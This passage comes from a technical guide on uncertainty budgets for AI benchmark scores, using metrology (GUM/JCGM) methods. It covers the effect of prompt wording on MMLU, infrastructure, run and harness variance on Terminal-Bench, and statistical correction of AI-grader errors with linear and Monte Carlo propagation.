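The 2.7 percent applies to an average over four wordings. An evaluator who used only one wording would have prompt terms four times as large, which would make up about 10 percent of the total.

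Messing also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the replies were incomplete, and Messing excluded this wording from the analysis. Including it and marking the incomplete replies wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7 to 70 percent.

Whether wording matters on MMLU depends on which wordings the evaluator accepts as valid. The evaluator can treat the prompt as part of the definition of the measurand, as a source of error, or as a setting to optimize, and each choice gives a different uncertainty for the same answers.

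### Calculating the prompt component

To treat the prompt as a source of error, an evaluator samples $V$ wordings, finds the accuracy $\bar y_v$ under each one, and calculates the variance of these accuracies around their mean $\bar y$:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(\bar y_v - \bar y)^2$$

The prompt component is $s/\sqrt{V}$ if the reported score is the average over all $V$ wordings, and $s$ if it comes from a single wording, however many wordings the evaluator tried to estimate $s$. Likewise, the laboratory in the gauge block budget divided by √5 for its five readings, not by √25 for the earlier comparisons.

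The lowest and highest accuracies across the four MMLU wordings differ by 1.4 points. Four draws from a normal distribution span 2.06 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation $s$ of the four accuracies is about 0.68 points. It must lie between 0.57 and 0.81, whatever the two middle values are. The prompt component of the uncertainty is 0.68 points for a score from one wording and 0.34 points for an average over all four. Treating the range as firm limits and dividing its half-width by √3 would give 0.40 points, which is too small because four wordings are unlikely to include the best and worst possible.

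Two things make the 0.68 uncertain. It comes from an average over three models, and a wording that helps one model may hurt another, so a single model's scores could vary more. It also comes from only 200 questions. If a wording affects some questions and not others, part of its effect will average out on a longer test. Writing $\sigma_v^2$ for the part that shifts all questions alike and $\sigma_{iv}^2$ for the part that differs from question to question, the prompt component for one model on $n$ questions is

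$$u_\text{prompt}^2 = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{iv}^2}{nV}$$

More questions reduce only the second term.

### An incompletely defined measurand

The length of the steel bar was one example of an incompletely defined measurand. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) gives another, the diameter of a bore (a drilled hole). No real hole is perfectly round, so at high accuracy the answer depends on where someone measures. JCGM's vocabulary of metrology calls the part of the uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in a definition "definitional uncertainty". It is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can achieve in practice. A more detailed definition can reduce it, but a better instrument cannot, because the hole has no single diameter. Any change in the detail of the definition gives a different definitional uncertainty.

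"The model's accuracy on MMLU" is incomplete in the same way. If it means accuracy with any prompt that asks for a letter, the definitional uncertainty estimated from the four wordings is about 0.7 points. If it means accuracy with any prompt that contains the question, the estimate must also include the fifth wording. Assuming that the other components stay the same, the 70 percent share implies a standard deviation of about 7 points. One wording that scored about 16 points below the others would be enough to produce it.

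The fifth wording could be left out because JCGM says that uncertainty is not meant to cover blunders in recording or analysing data. Marking a reply wrong because it was cut off is arguably such a blunder, since the model might have known the answer. This justifies the exclusion if the evaluator wants to measure how much the models know. It is less convincing for a company whose product limits the length of replies and whose customers will type questions without instructions about format.

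### Fixed, random or optimized

An evaluator who makes the prompt part of the definition of what is measured publishes its exact text and claims nothing about other wordings. The prompt component is then zero, just as the item component is zero for benchmark accuracy. JCGM gives an electrical example of the same choice, in which a laboratory calibrates a voltage standard against a reference whose value metrologists have fixed by convention. The result has a relative uncertainty of 2 × 10⁻⁸ when expressed in terms of that convention, but the uncertainty is 20 times larger in volts because the conventional value is uncertain in volts. The smaller figure is correct for comparing laboratories that use the same convention. Similarly, a score with a fixed prompt suits a leaderboard on which every model gets that prompt, but it gives little information about the results users will get with their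 own prompts.

If the score is meant to apply to those users, the measurand is the average accuracy over all acceptable wordings, and the wordings tested are a sample. The evaluator then needs a rule for which wordings are acceptable. Messing requires variants to keep the same task, question text, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Evaluators seldom draw wordings at random from all the acceptable ones, a weakness this component shares with the components for items and graders.

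Some evaluators search for the best prompt because they want to know the best a model can do, for example when they test for dangerous abilities. The winning prompt's score tends to be too high, as with the best of many private entries on Chatbot Arena. Choosing the wording on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes that bias. The result is still a lower limit on what the model can do, since a better prompt may exist, and a symmetric ± cannot express that. Optimizing the prompt for only one model also makes comparisons unfair, since with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, the best of 20 wordings would beat the average wording by about 1.3 points.

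The table applies these choices to a model that answers each question once and scores 84.6 percent. The uncertainty from questions and chance alone is 2.55 points for 200 questions and 0.31 points for 14,000.

| Treatment of the prompt | Prompt component (points) | Combined, 200 questions | Combined, 14,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the definition | 0 | 2.55 | 0.31 |
| Source of error, one wording | 0.68 | 2.64 | 0.75 |
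| Source of error, four wordings, each on a quarter of the questions | 0.34 | 2.57 | 0.46 |
| Optimized, then scored on new questions | 0, plus an allowance for better prompts | At least 2.55 | At least 0.31 |

With 200 questions, the choice hardly matters. With the full benchmark, a single wording can account for more than four-fifths of the variance, if its effect is the same on all questions. The estimate of 0.68 has only three degrees of freedom, which further widens the interval. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula would give a 95 percent interval of ± 2.1 points for the full benchmark, compared with ± 0.6 when the prompt is part of the definition.

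Evaluators can also report several numbers for the wordings instead of one. According to JCGM, when a phenomenon has a distribution of values, the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution. An evaluator could therefore report the average accuracy over a published list of wordings, along with the lowest and highest. This would suit a case like the fifth wording, where four results are close together and one is far away, because a standard deviation of 7 points describes neither the four close results nor the distant one.

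### Why other studies found larger effects

Older models were much more sensitive to formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points for Llama 2 13B. They also cite a researcher's report that an unreleased model, then scoring in the 40s on MMLU, gained 6 to 10 points when its options were labelled "(A)" instead of "A". The 76 points is the largest difference across many tasks and formats. A maximum like that grows with the number of combinations tried, so it can't go into a budget as a standard uncertainty.

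Part of the effect came from prompts that did not explain the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MMLU averaged 51.2 percent with the minimal prompts and 68.9 percent with the fuller ones. The standard deviation between prompts fell from 20.7 points to 0.7, which is almost the same as the estimate from Messing's four wordings.

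Pecher and colleagues took the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Minimal prompts often gave all the permitted answers tiny probabilities, which made the choice between them unreliable. Pecher and colleagues count the formatting study by Sclar and colleagues among those that used such prompts. Clear instructions did not always help, and they lowered accuracy for all three base models on a news classification task.

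Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) still found a large effect in *Brittlebench*, where they altered benchmark questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning. These changes accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The share was over half on MMLU.

Those shares concern the variance of single answers, whereas Messing's 2.7 percent concerns the variance of an average. A 50 percent share of the variance of single answers is compatible with either a small or a large effect on the benchmark score. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on 1,000 questions, so that a single answer has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and half of this comes from wording. If changes of wording affect each question independently, most of the effects cancel, and the score has a standard deviation across wordings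 of about √(0.08/1000), or 0.9 points. If every question shifted together, the standard deviation would be √0.08, or 28 points. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so their figure includes run-to-run variation, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

The two studies also changed different text. Romanou and colleagues put typos into the questions, with a 50% chance of a typo in each word, while Messing did not change the questions. The next table shows the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

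| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing or split words, stray spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added persona, emotional appeal or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Of these, paraphrasing is the closest to what Messing varied, and for three of the four models its effect is about as small as the one Messing found. The effect is larger for GPT-5, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the figure may not hold for its usual settings.

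Typos nearly always lower the score, so their effect is systematic. An evaluator whose measurand is accuracy on questions as people type them should therefore estimate the drop and correct for it. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average from 78.6 to 74.4 percent. A correction of that size would be too large for most users, who mistype far fewer than half their words.

Both commercial models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Still, the results suggest that better models remain sensitive to wording. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from damaged wording fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

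Wording can also change the order of models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Qwen 3 8B normally led Llama 3.3 70B by 12.1 points, but by only 2.3 with quotation marks around the prompt. When two models get the same $V$ wordings, any effect the wordings have on both models cancels in the difference between their scores, but the wording-by-model component $\sigma_{vm}^2$ still adds $2\sigma_{vm}^2/V$ to the variance of that difference.

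The prompt component also depends on what the evaluator scores, even for the same kind of task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase et al., 2026) found that prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in the originality of models' ideas but only 4 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. It is therefore safer to estimate the prompt component from a small pilot with several wordings than to borrow a figure from another benchmark.

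### Questions, wordings and repeats

Messing also simulated three ways to use a fixed number of model calls on the 200 MMLU questions. A repeat-heavy design used one wording and three runs per question. A single-pass design used one wording and one run per question, which covered more questions with the same number of calls. A guided design began with a pilot on 30 questions and then used a decision study to choose what to add.

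The guided design added questions first, because they accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and added new wordings only after using the other 170 questions. The repeat-heavy design had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the guided design at every budget. The single-pass design stopped improving when it ran out of questions, and at larger budgets its error was about twice the guided design's. The guided design's 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy at least 97 percent of the time, while the repeat-heavy design's intervals contained it 91 and 93 percent of the time at the two smallest budgets.

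The advantage over the single-pass design depends on treating the prompt's wording as a source of error. Once a single-pass design has used every question, most of its remaining error is probably the difference between the score with its one wording and the average score across all four. If the definition of the measured quantity specified that wording, the difference would not count as error, and extra calls would be better used for repeats.

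The full benchmark has 70 times as many questions, but the prompt component becomes important well before an evaluator runs out of them. With the figures above, it equals the component from questions and chance at about 2,800 questions, and with more questions than that, the prompt component is larger if the evaluator uses a single wording. The evaluator can use more wordings without making more calls by giving each question one wording chosen at random. With 20 wordings spread over 14,000 questions in this way, the prompt component would fall to 0.15 points and the combined standard uncertainty to 0.34, close to the 0.31 from questions and chance alone.

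## Terminal-Bench: uncertainty from agent software and computing resources

Terminal-Bench measures how well AI agents complete command-line tasks, such as repairing a code repository or training a small text classifier. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment with its own files and software) and a set of tests that run when the agent stops. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the agent passes a task only if every test succeeds, and leaderboard scores normally average five runs of each task.

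A model can answer an MMLU question with a single letter, but on Terminal-Bench it may work for hours inside a harness, which may summarize the model's earlier work when the record grows too long. The container may run out of memory, the time limit may expire, or a website the task depends on may have changed. The uncertainty budget therefore needs entries that a budget for a question set doesn't, and the evaluator must decide which of these failures count against the agent.

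### Memory limits and crashes

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Container software has two memory settings, an amount it guarantees and a limit above which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the amount recommended for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

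To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Three of the six show the pattern:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
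| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing computing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. This hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while the share of runs that crashed fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every rescued run had passed, more than half of that gain must have come from something other than fewer crashes.

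Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits allow approaches that tight limits rule out. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Extra resources therefore make the test more reliable up to a point, but beyond that they change what it measures. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

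An evaluator might correct for crashes by leaving the crashed runs out of the average. If 50 runs out of 100 pass and 6 crash, the score becomes 50 out of 94, or 53 percent. That would be right if the crashed runs would have passed as often as the others, but Anthropic's results indicate that most would have failed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to exclude about 27 percent of the runs in one analysis because of infrastructure errors. With that many runs missing, the cause of the errors matters, because a provider's outage may affect all tasks equally, whereas memory failures remove mostly runs of demanding tasks.

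### Variation from run to run

Agents' scores also vary between runs when nothing breaks. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. These gaps are consistent with the reported standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, since ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average.

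With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-run scores must differ by about 4.2 points to be significantly different, even on the same tasks. Many claimed improvements are smaller. Averaging five runs of each system lowers the threshold to 1.9 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because model servers process requests in batches and in parallel, which can cause small rounding differences that change a word. Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the standard deviation was 1.0 point at either temperature, but the average score fell from 31.4 percent at the usual setting to 20.4 percent at zero, so setting the temperature to zero would have changed the measurand.

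Those standard deviations are smaller than the simple binomial formula gives, which for a score of 31.4 percent on 500 tasks is 2.1 points. As with GPQA Diamond, that formula overstates the uncertainty for fixed tasks. Yet Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. Their starting point is a different prediction. They estimate an agent's chance of passing each task much as the mixed models for GPQA Diamond do, then let the real chance differ from that estimate by using a Beta-Binomial distribution. In its standard form, the number of passes in $r$ runs with an average chance $\mu$ has the variance

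$$r\mu(1-\mu)\left[1+\frac{r-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

A small $\kappa$ means the real chances are widely scattered. For example, with five runs and $\kappa = 4$, the variance is 1.8 times the binomial value. This model fitted much better than the binomial on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. The ranking of agents barely changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

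This extra variation could arise because an agent is unusually good or bad at particular tasks, an effect that averages out as tasks are added. It could also arise because conditions change between runs and affect every task at once, which adding tasks cannot fix. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they did not measure the effect. A Type A evaluation based on five runs from one afternoon would miss this variation, so Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several days.

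### The harness and the clock

Changing the harness can move a score by as much as changing the model. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

Such gaps come partly from speed. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit, with the share ranging from 18 percent for Google's Gemini CLI to 68 percent for Claude Code. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's harness, Codex, than in Terminus 2, the benchmark's baseline harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed 32 times as much time, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. The size of the harness effect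 therefore depends on the time limit. Similarly, in the gauge block budget, the effect of temperature depended on how unequally the two blocks expanded.

Averaged over many models, scores differ much less between harnesses than between models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares systems on many benchmarks and finds a 45-point gap between the best and worst models but only a 9-point gap between the best and worst harnesses. However, its regression assumes each harness has the same effect on every model, so it can't detect a harness that helps one model and hurts another.

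Other studies show that this happens. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses. Each harness came first for at least one model, and no two differed on average, but with one model two of the harnesses were 14 points apart. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither was consistently better. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found smaller gaps of 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

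Messing estimated the standard deviation of this interaction at 3.5 points, using 22,198 runs of 17 models in six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Messing treats harnesses as variants of the prompt, since a harness sets the model's instructions as well as its tools and working loop. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the harness interaction do not separate any of these pairs.

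If two models run in the same harness, the 3.5-point interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard uncertainty of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. The difference would have to be nearly 10 points to be significant, even with unlimited tasks and runs. Testing both models in six harnesses would lower that threshold to about 4 points.

The estimate depends on which harnesses the evaluator accepts. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Including such a case would inflate the standard deviation, much as the fifth wording did on MMLU.

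### Measuring a model or a system

Many researchers conclude that the tested object is the model together with its harness, because the harness affects every step of a run and an agent can't run without one. On this view, the 3.5 points are not error. If Claude Opus 4.5 works unusually well in Claude Code, that is a real property of the product a customer would buy.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks and shows how much reliability depends on whether the benchmark is used to rank models or complete systems. For ranking models, the error variance has essentially the same form as Anand's formula for MT-Bench, with harnesses in place of graders, so adding tasks does not reduce the model-by-harness component. For ranking complete systems, that component counts as part of the differences the test is meant to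 detect instead of as error. The generalizability coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise the coefficients for models by at most 0.097.

The low coefficients for models are uncertain because most leaderboards contain few direct comparisons of harnesses. The data for SWE-bench Verified Mini include 24 models and two harnesses but only 26 pairings, so at most two of the models ran in both. Hardy and colleagues' statistical model can still produce an estimate from such data, but that estimate relies heavily on prior assumptions.

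The effect on a budget is easy to calculate for one published score. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, scores 78.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the leaderboard on Harbor, the platform that hosts the benchmark, lists an uncertainty of ± 2.6. With five runs of 89 tasks, chance variation between runs cannot produce a standard uncertainty above √(0.789 × 0.211 / 445), or 1.9 points, so the ± 2.6 is presumably a 95 percent interval. Dividing 2.6 by 1.96 gives a run-to-run component of 1.3 points. The formulas used for GPQA Diamond then give a component of 3.1 points for the choice of tasks.

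| What the score describes | Components (points) | Combined standard uncertainty | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| This system on these 89 tasks | Runs 1.3 | 1.3 | ± 2.6 |
| This system on similar tasks | Runs 1.3, tasks 3.1 | 3.4 | ± 6.7 |
| This model on similar tasks in similar harnesses | Runs 1.3, tasks 3.1, harness 3.5 | 4.9 | ± 9.6 |

The harness figure is a Type B component taken from version 2.0, and it may be too large for a score this close to 100 percent. But the last row omits the average difference between harnesses. That difference cancels when comparing two models that share a harness, but not in a single model's score.

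Treating the whole system, rather than the model, as the object being measured reduces the uncertainty, but only if the score is labelled as the system's. Epoch AI, a research group, collects Terminal-Bench scores for combinations of model and harness, then lists only the best combination for each model. With a model-harness interaction of 3.5 points, the best of four equally good harnesses would beat their average by about 3.6 points just because it happened to suit the model. The best score may be a fair estimate of what the model can do with a well-chosen harness, but it is too high as an estimate of the model's average performance, and it favours models that people have tried in more harnesses.

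### Fixing, correcting or carrying a known effect

An evaluator who knows that a setting affects the score can fix the setting in the definition of the measurand, correct the score to a reference setting, or include the effect as a component of uncertainty. Anthropic's memory results illustrate each option for a score obtained under strict limits.

If the definition specifies strict limits, the component is zero, but the score is weak evidence of how agents perform with more memory. Correcting the score to unlimited memory would add 6 points. The budget would then include the standard uncertainty of this shift, which Anthropic's significance test (p < 0.01) implies is at most about 2.3 points. Correcting to three times the recommended memory makes less sense, because the shift of about 2 points is no larger than its uncertainty. Both corrections apply only to the Claude model that Anthropic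 tested, since the size of the effect varied between models. Treating the effect as uncertainty instead of correcting for it suits a reader who does not know which limits the evaluator used. If the score could lie anywhere in the 6-point range, a rectangular distribution gives a component of 3/√3, or 1.7 points.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in 2026, uses fixed settings. Following Anthropic's method, the maintainers ran the tasks with ample headroom and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Terminal-Bench reports that every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The sensitivity coefficient is close to zero at this setting, so a slightly slower computer should hardly change the score. The gauge block laboratory gained the same advantage by working within 0.1 °C of 20 °C. However, the score now barely reflects speed, which a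 customer may care about. The limits also suit some models better than others. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

Faulty tasks need correction. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 16 tasks the instructions did not match the tests, 12 depended on something external that had changed since their release, and 8 had unsuitable resources or environments. Some tasks had more than one of these problems. The pass rate on one programming task rose from 5 to 80 percent after repair because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Some repairs lowered scores by removing credit for wrong answers.

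Across all 89 tasks, the repairs raised the average pass rate by about 4 points, but the change varied too much between agents to correct old scores by adding 4 points to each. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, while Buchanan and colleagues found that the two weakest of their 19 agents lost accuracy. The repairs mostly affected hard tasks, which weak agents failed both before and after the repairs. The order of the agents changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.958, although some moved by up to three places. To correct one agent's score, an evaluator has to run or grade the tasks again.

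The maintainers have built that rule into their version numbers. A change to the first number means evaluators must rerun the agents, because the tasks or resources have changed. A change to the second means they can regrade saved outputs with the new tests. A change to the third means the old results remain valid. Regrading became easier in version 3.0, which saves the agent's output and tests it in a separate container.

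Version 4.0 required a rerun. It fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because every current model family solved them in all five runs. Removing such tasks helps distinguish models but also changes the measurand. A model that solved 34.4 percent of the 74 tasks in version 3.0, including those two, would drop to 32.6 percent from their removal alone. If the tasks vary as much as before, having 66 tasks instead of 74 also makes the component for the choice of tasks about 6 percent larger. Snorkel AI, which contributed tasks, says the margins on the new scores reflect run-to-run variance, so they still omit that component.

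## Correcting a score for grader mistakes: linear and Monte Carlo propagation

An AI grader passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones. These mistakes make a weak model's score too high, because many of its answers are wrong and some of those pass. They make a strong model's score too low, because most of its answers are right and some of those fail. So no fixed correction, such as subtracting 2 points, suits every model.

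### The measurement equation

Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of right answers that the grader passes, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. The expected pass rate $p$ combines the right answers it passes correctly and the wrong ones it passes by mistake:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

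Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, where $q_1$ is the test's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI graders and combined it with an uncertainty calculation. The denominator, Youden's $J$, measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes both at the same rate.

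### A linear budget

Suppose a grader passes 80 percent of a model's answers to 500 items. In a separate set of 200 answers checked by people, the grader passed 95 of the 100 right answers and failed 85 of the 100 wrong ones. Then $J$ is 0.80 and the corrected accuracy is 0.65/0.80, or 81.25 percent.

Each input is a proportion, so the binomial formula gives its standard uncertainty. Differentiating the equation gives sensitivity coefficients of $1/J$ for $p$, $-\theta/J$ for $q_1$ and $(1-\theta)/J$ for $q_0$.

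| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, $p$ | 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| Right answers passed, $q_1$ | 0.95 | 2.2 | −1.02 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers failed, $q_0$ | 0.85 | 3.6 | 0.23 | 0.8 |
| Combined | | | | 3.3 |

The least certain input, $q_0$, contributes least to the combined uncertainty because few of this model's answers are wrong. The combined standard uncertainty is 3.3 points. The uncorrected score has a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points, but that score estimates a different measurand, the share of answers that this grader would pass.

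In this case the correction may not be worth making. If the grader's true rates are exactly 0.95 and 0.85, the raw score is 1.25 points too low and has a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points. Its typical error is then 2.2 points, less than the corrected score's 3.3. Greiner showed in 2003 that correction can increase the error in disease estimates, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The bias is small here because the grader's two kinds of mistakes cancel at a true accuracy of 75 percent. For a model with a true accuracy of 40 percent, the same grader would report 47 percent, and the correction would clearly help.

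Adding test items can't reduce the combined uncertainty below 2.4 points, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the human checks. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the checks unequally between right and wrong answers, based on a small pilot. In this example, their rule assigns about 140 checks to right answers and 60 to wrong ones, which lowers the combined uncertainty from 3.3 to 3.1 points.

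An evaluator may not need the grader at all. If people marked 200 randomly chosen answers and the evaluator used only those marks, the standard uncertainty would be 2.8 points. With the original 100 checks of each kind, using the grader gives a smaller uncertainty only when the test has more than about 1,200 items. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven graders on Chatbot Arena votes. Human marking alone was more precise for all seven, even assuming an unlimited supply of graded answers. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, a corrected score from GPT-4.1-mini could be more precise than human marking alone.

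### Where the linear method fails

If the grader passes 97 percent of the answers, the formula gives a true accuracy of 102.5 percent. A grader that passes only 95 percent of right answers should not pass 97 percent of any set of answers, except by chance, so $q_1$ is probably higher than the 100 checks suggested. Linear propagation gives a standard uncertainty of 3.0 points and a 95 percent interval from 96.7 to 108.3, most of which is impossible because it lies above 100 percent.

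The linear method replaces the equation with a straight line through the best estimates and assumes a symmetric, normal distribution around the result. Near a limit, the possible values lie mostly or entirely on one side of the result, so a symmetric distribution describes them badly. The calculated uncertainty can also fall to zero there.

The Monte Carlo supplement to the GUM has an example of this from the calibration of a power meter. The fraction of power lost to reflection is $X_1^2 + X_2^2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two parts of a reflection coefficient. The best estimate of each is zero, with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The slope of a square at zero is zero, so both sensitivity coefficients are zero and the linear method gives a standard uncertainty of zero. The correct value is 50 parts per million. Adding the second-order terms gives this value, but the resulting 95 percent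 interval, from −98 to 98 parts per million, includes negative losses, which are impossible.

### The Monte Carlo method

JCGM's alternative is to work with whole distributions instead of standard deviations. For the grader correction, the steps are:

1. Assign each input a distribution. If an evaluator starts by treating all values of a proportion as equally likely and then observes $S$ successes and $F$ failures, Bayes' theorem gives a beta distribution, Beta$(S+1, F+1)$. For $q_1$ this is Beta(96, 6).
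2. Draw one random value of $p$, $q_1$ and $q_0$ from their distributions.
3. Calculate $\theta$ from the three values.
4. Repeat this many times and sort the results.
5. Take the average as the estimate and the standard deviation as the standard uncertainty. For a 95 percent interval, cut off 2.5 percent of the results at each end.
6. Check that more draws would not change the answer noticeably.

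The Monte Carlo method needs no sensitivity coefficients. At a pass rate of 80 percent, it gives an estimate of 81.9 percent, a standard uncertainty of 3.4 percentage points and an interval from about 76 to 89 percent, compared with 75 to 88 percent for the linear method. Much of the difference comes from the starting assumption in the first step, which lowers the average value of $q_1$ from 0.95 to 0.94.

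For step 6, JCGM advises at least 200,000 draws for a 95 percent interval and says that a million will often give the interval's length to one or two significant digits. An evaluator can instead run batches of 10,000 draws until the estimate, the standard uncertainty and both ends of the interval are stable. JCGM treats each of these values as stable when twice the standard deviation of its average across batches is below half a unit in the last digit worth reporting. The draws take seconds and require no new model answers. More draws reduce only the simulation error, so even a million can't compensate for having just 100 checked answers.

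JCGM also recommends using Monte Carlo to test the linear method. The linear result passes if both ends of its interval match the Monte Carlo interval to within half a unit in the last reported digit of the uncertainty. If the evaluator reports the uncertainty here as 3 points, the tolerance is 0.5 points. The linear interval fails because its ends are off by about 0.8 and 1.4 points.

### Draws beyond the limit

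Monte Carlo does not automatically keep accuracy at or below 100 percent. With a pass rate of 97 percent, about 88 percent of the draws give an accuracy above 100 percent, because the drawn pass rate is larger than the drawn $q_1$. JCGM acknowledges a similar problem with the power meter, where the calculation allows the loss to exceed 100 percent, and says that a rigorous treatment would use Bayesian inference.

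A simple remedy is to discard the impossible draws. This is almost the same as a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all true accuracies from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The remaining draws average about 98.9 percent and are concentrated near 100 percent, so the type of interval matters. A symmetric interval, which leaves out 2.5 percent of the draws at each end, runs from about 96.7 to 99.96 percent and so excludes 100 percent, the most probable value. The shortest interval containing 95 percent of the draws runs from about 97.2 to 100 percent. For the power meter, the symmetric interval is 1 to 184 parts per million and the shortest is 0 to 150. JCGM asks laboratories to state which kind they used.

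Lee and colleagues instead adjust the linear interval by adding one or two imaginary successes and failures to each count, then cut it off at 0 and 100 percent. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time, whatever that accuracy was. At a pass rate of 97 percent, their formula gives an interval of 97.3 to 100 percent, close to the shortest Monte Carlo interval.

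At a pass rate of 99 percent, however, cutting the interval off at 100 percent leaves only 99.9 to 100, because most of the interval lies above that limit. Discarding the impossible draws, which put the score above 100 percent, gives about 98.7 to 100. A method can have the right coverage over many tests and still give a misleadingly narrow interval in an unusual one. Only about 0.4 percent of the draws are possible at this pass rate, which is a strong sign that the grader passes more than 95 percent of right answers on this test. The evaluator should therefore check $q_1$ again.

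### A perfect score on 30 questions

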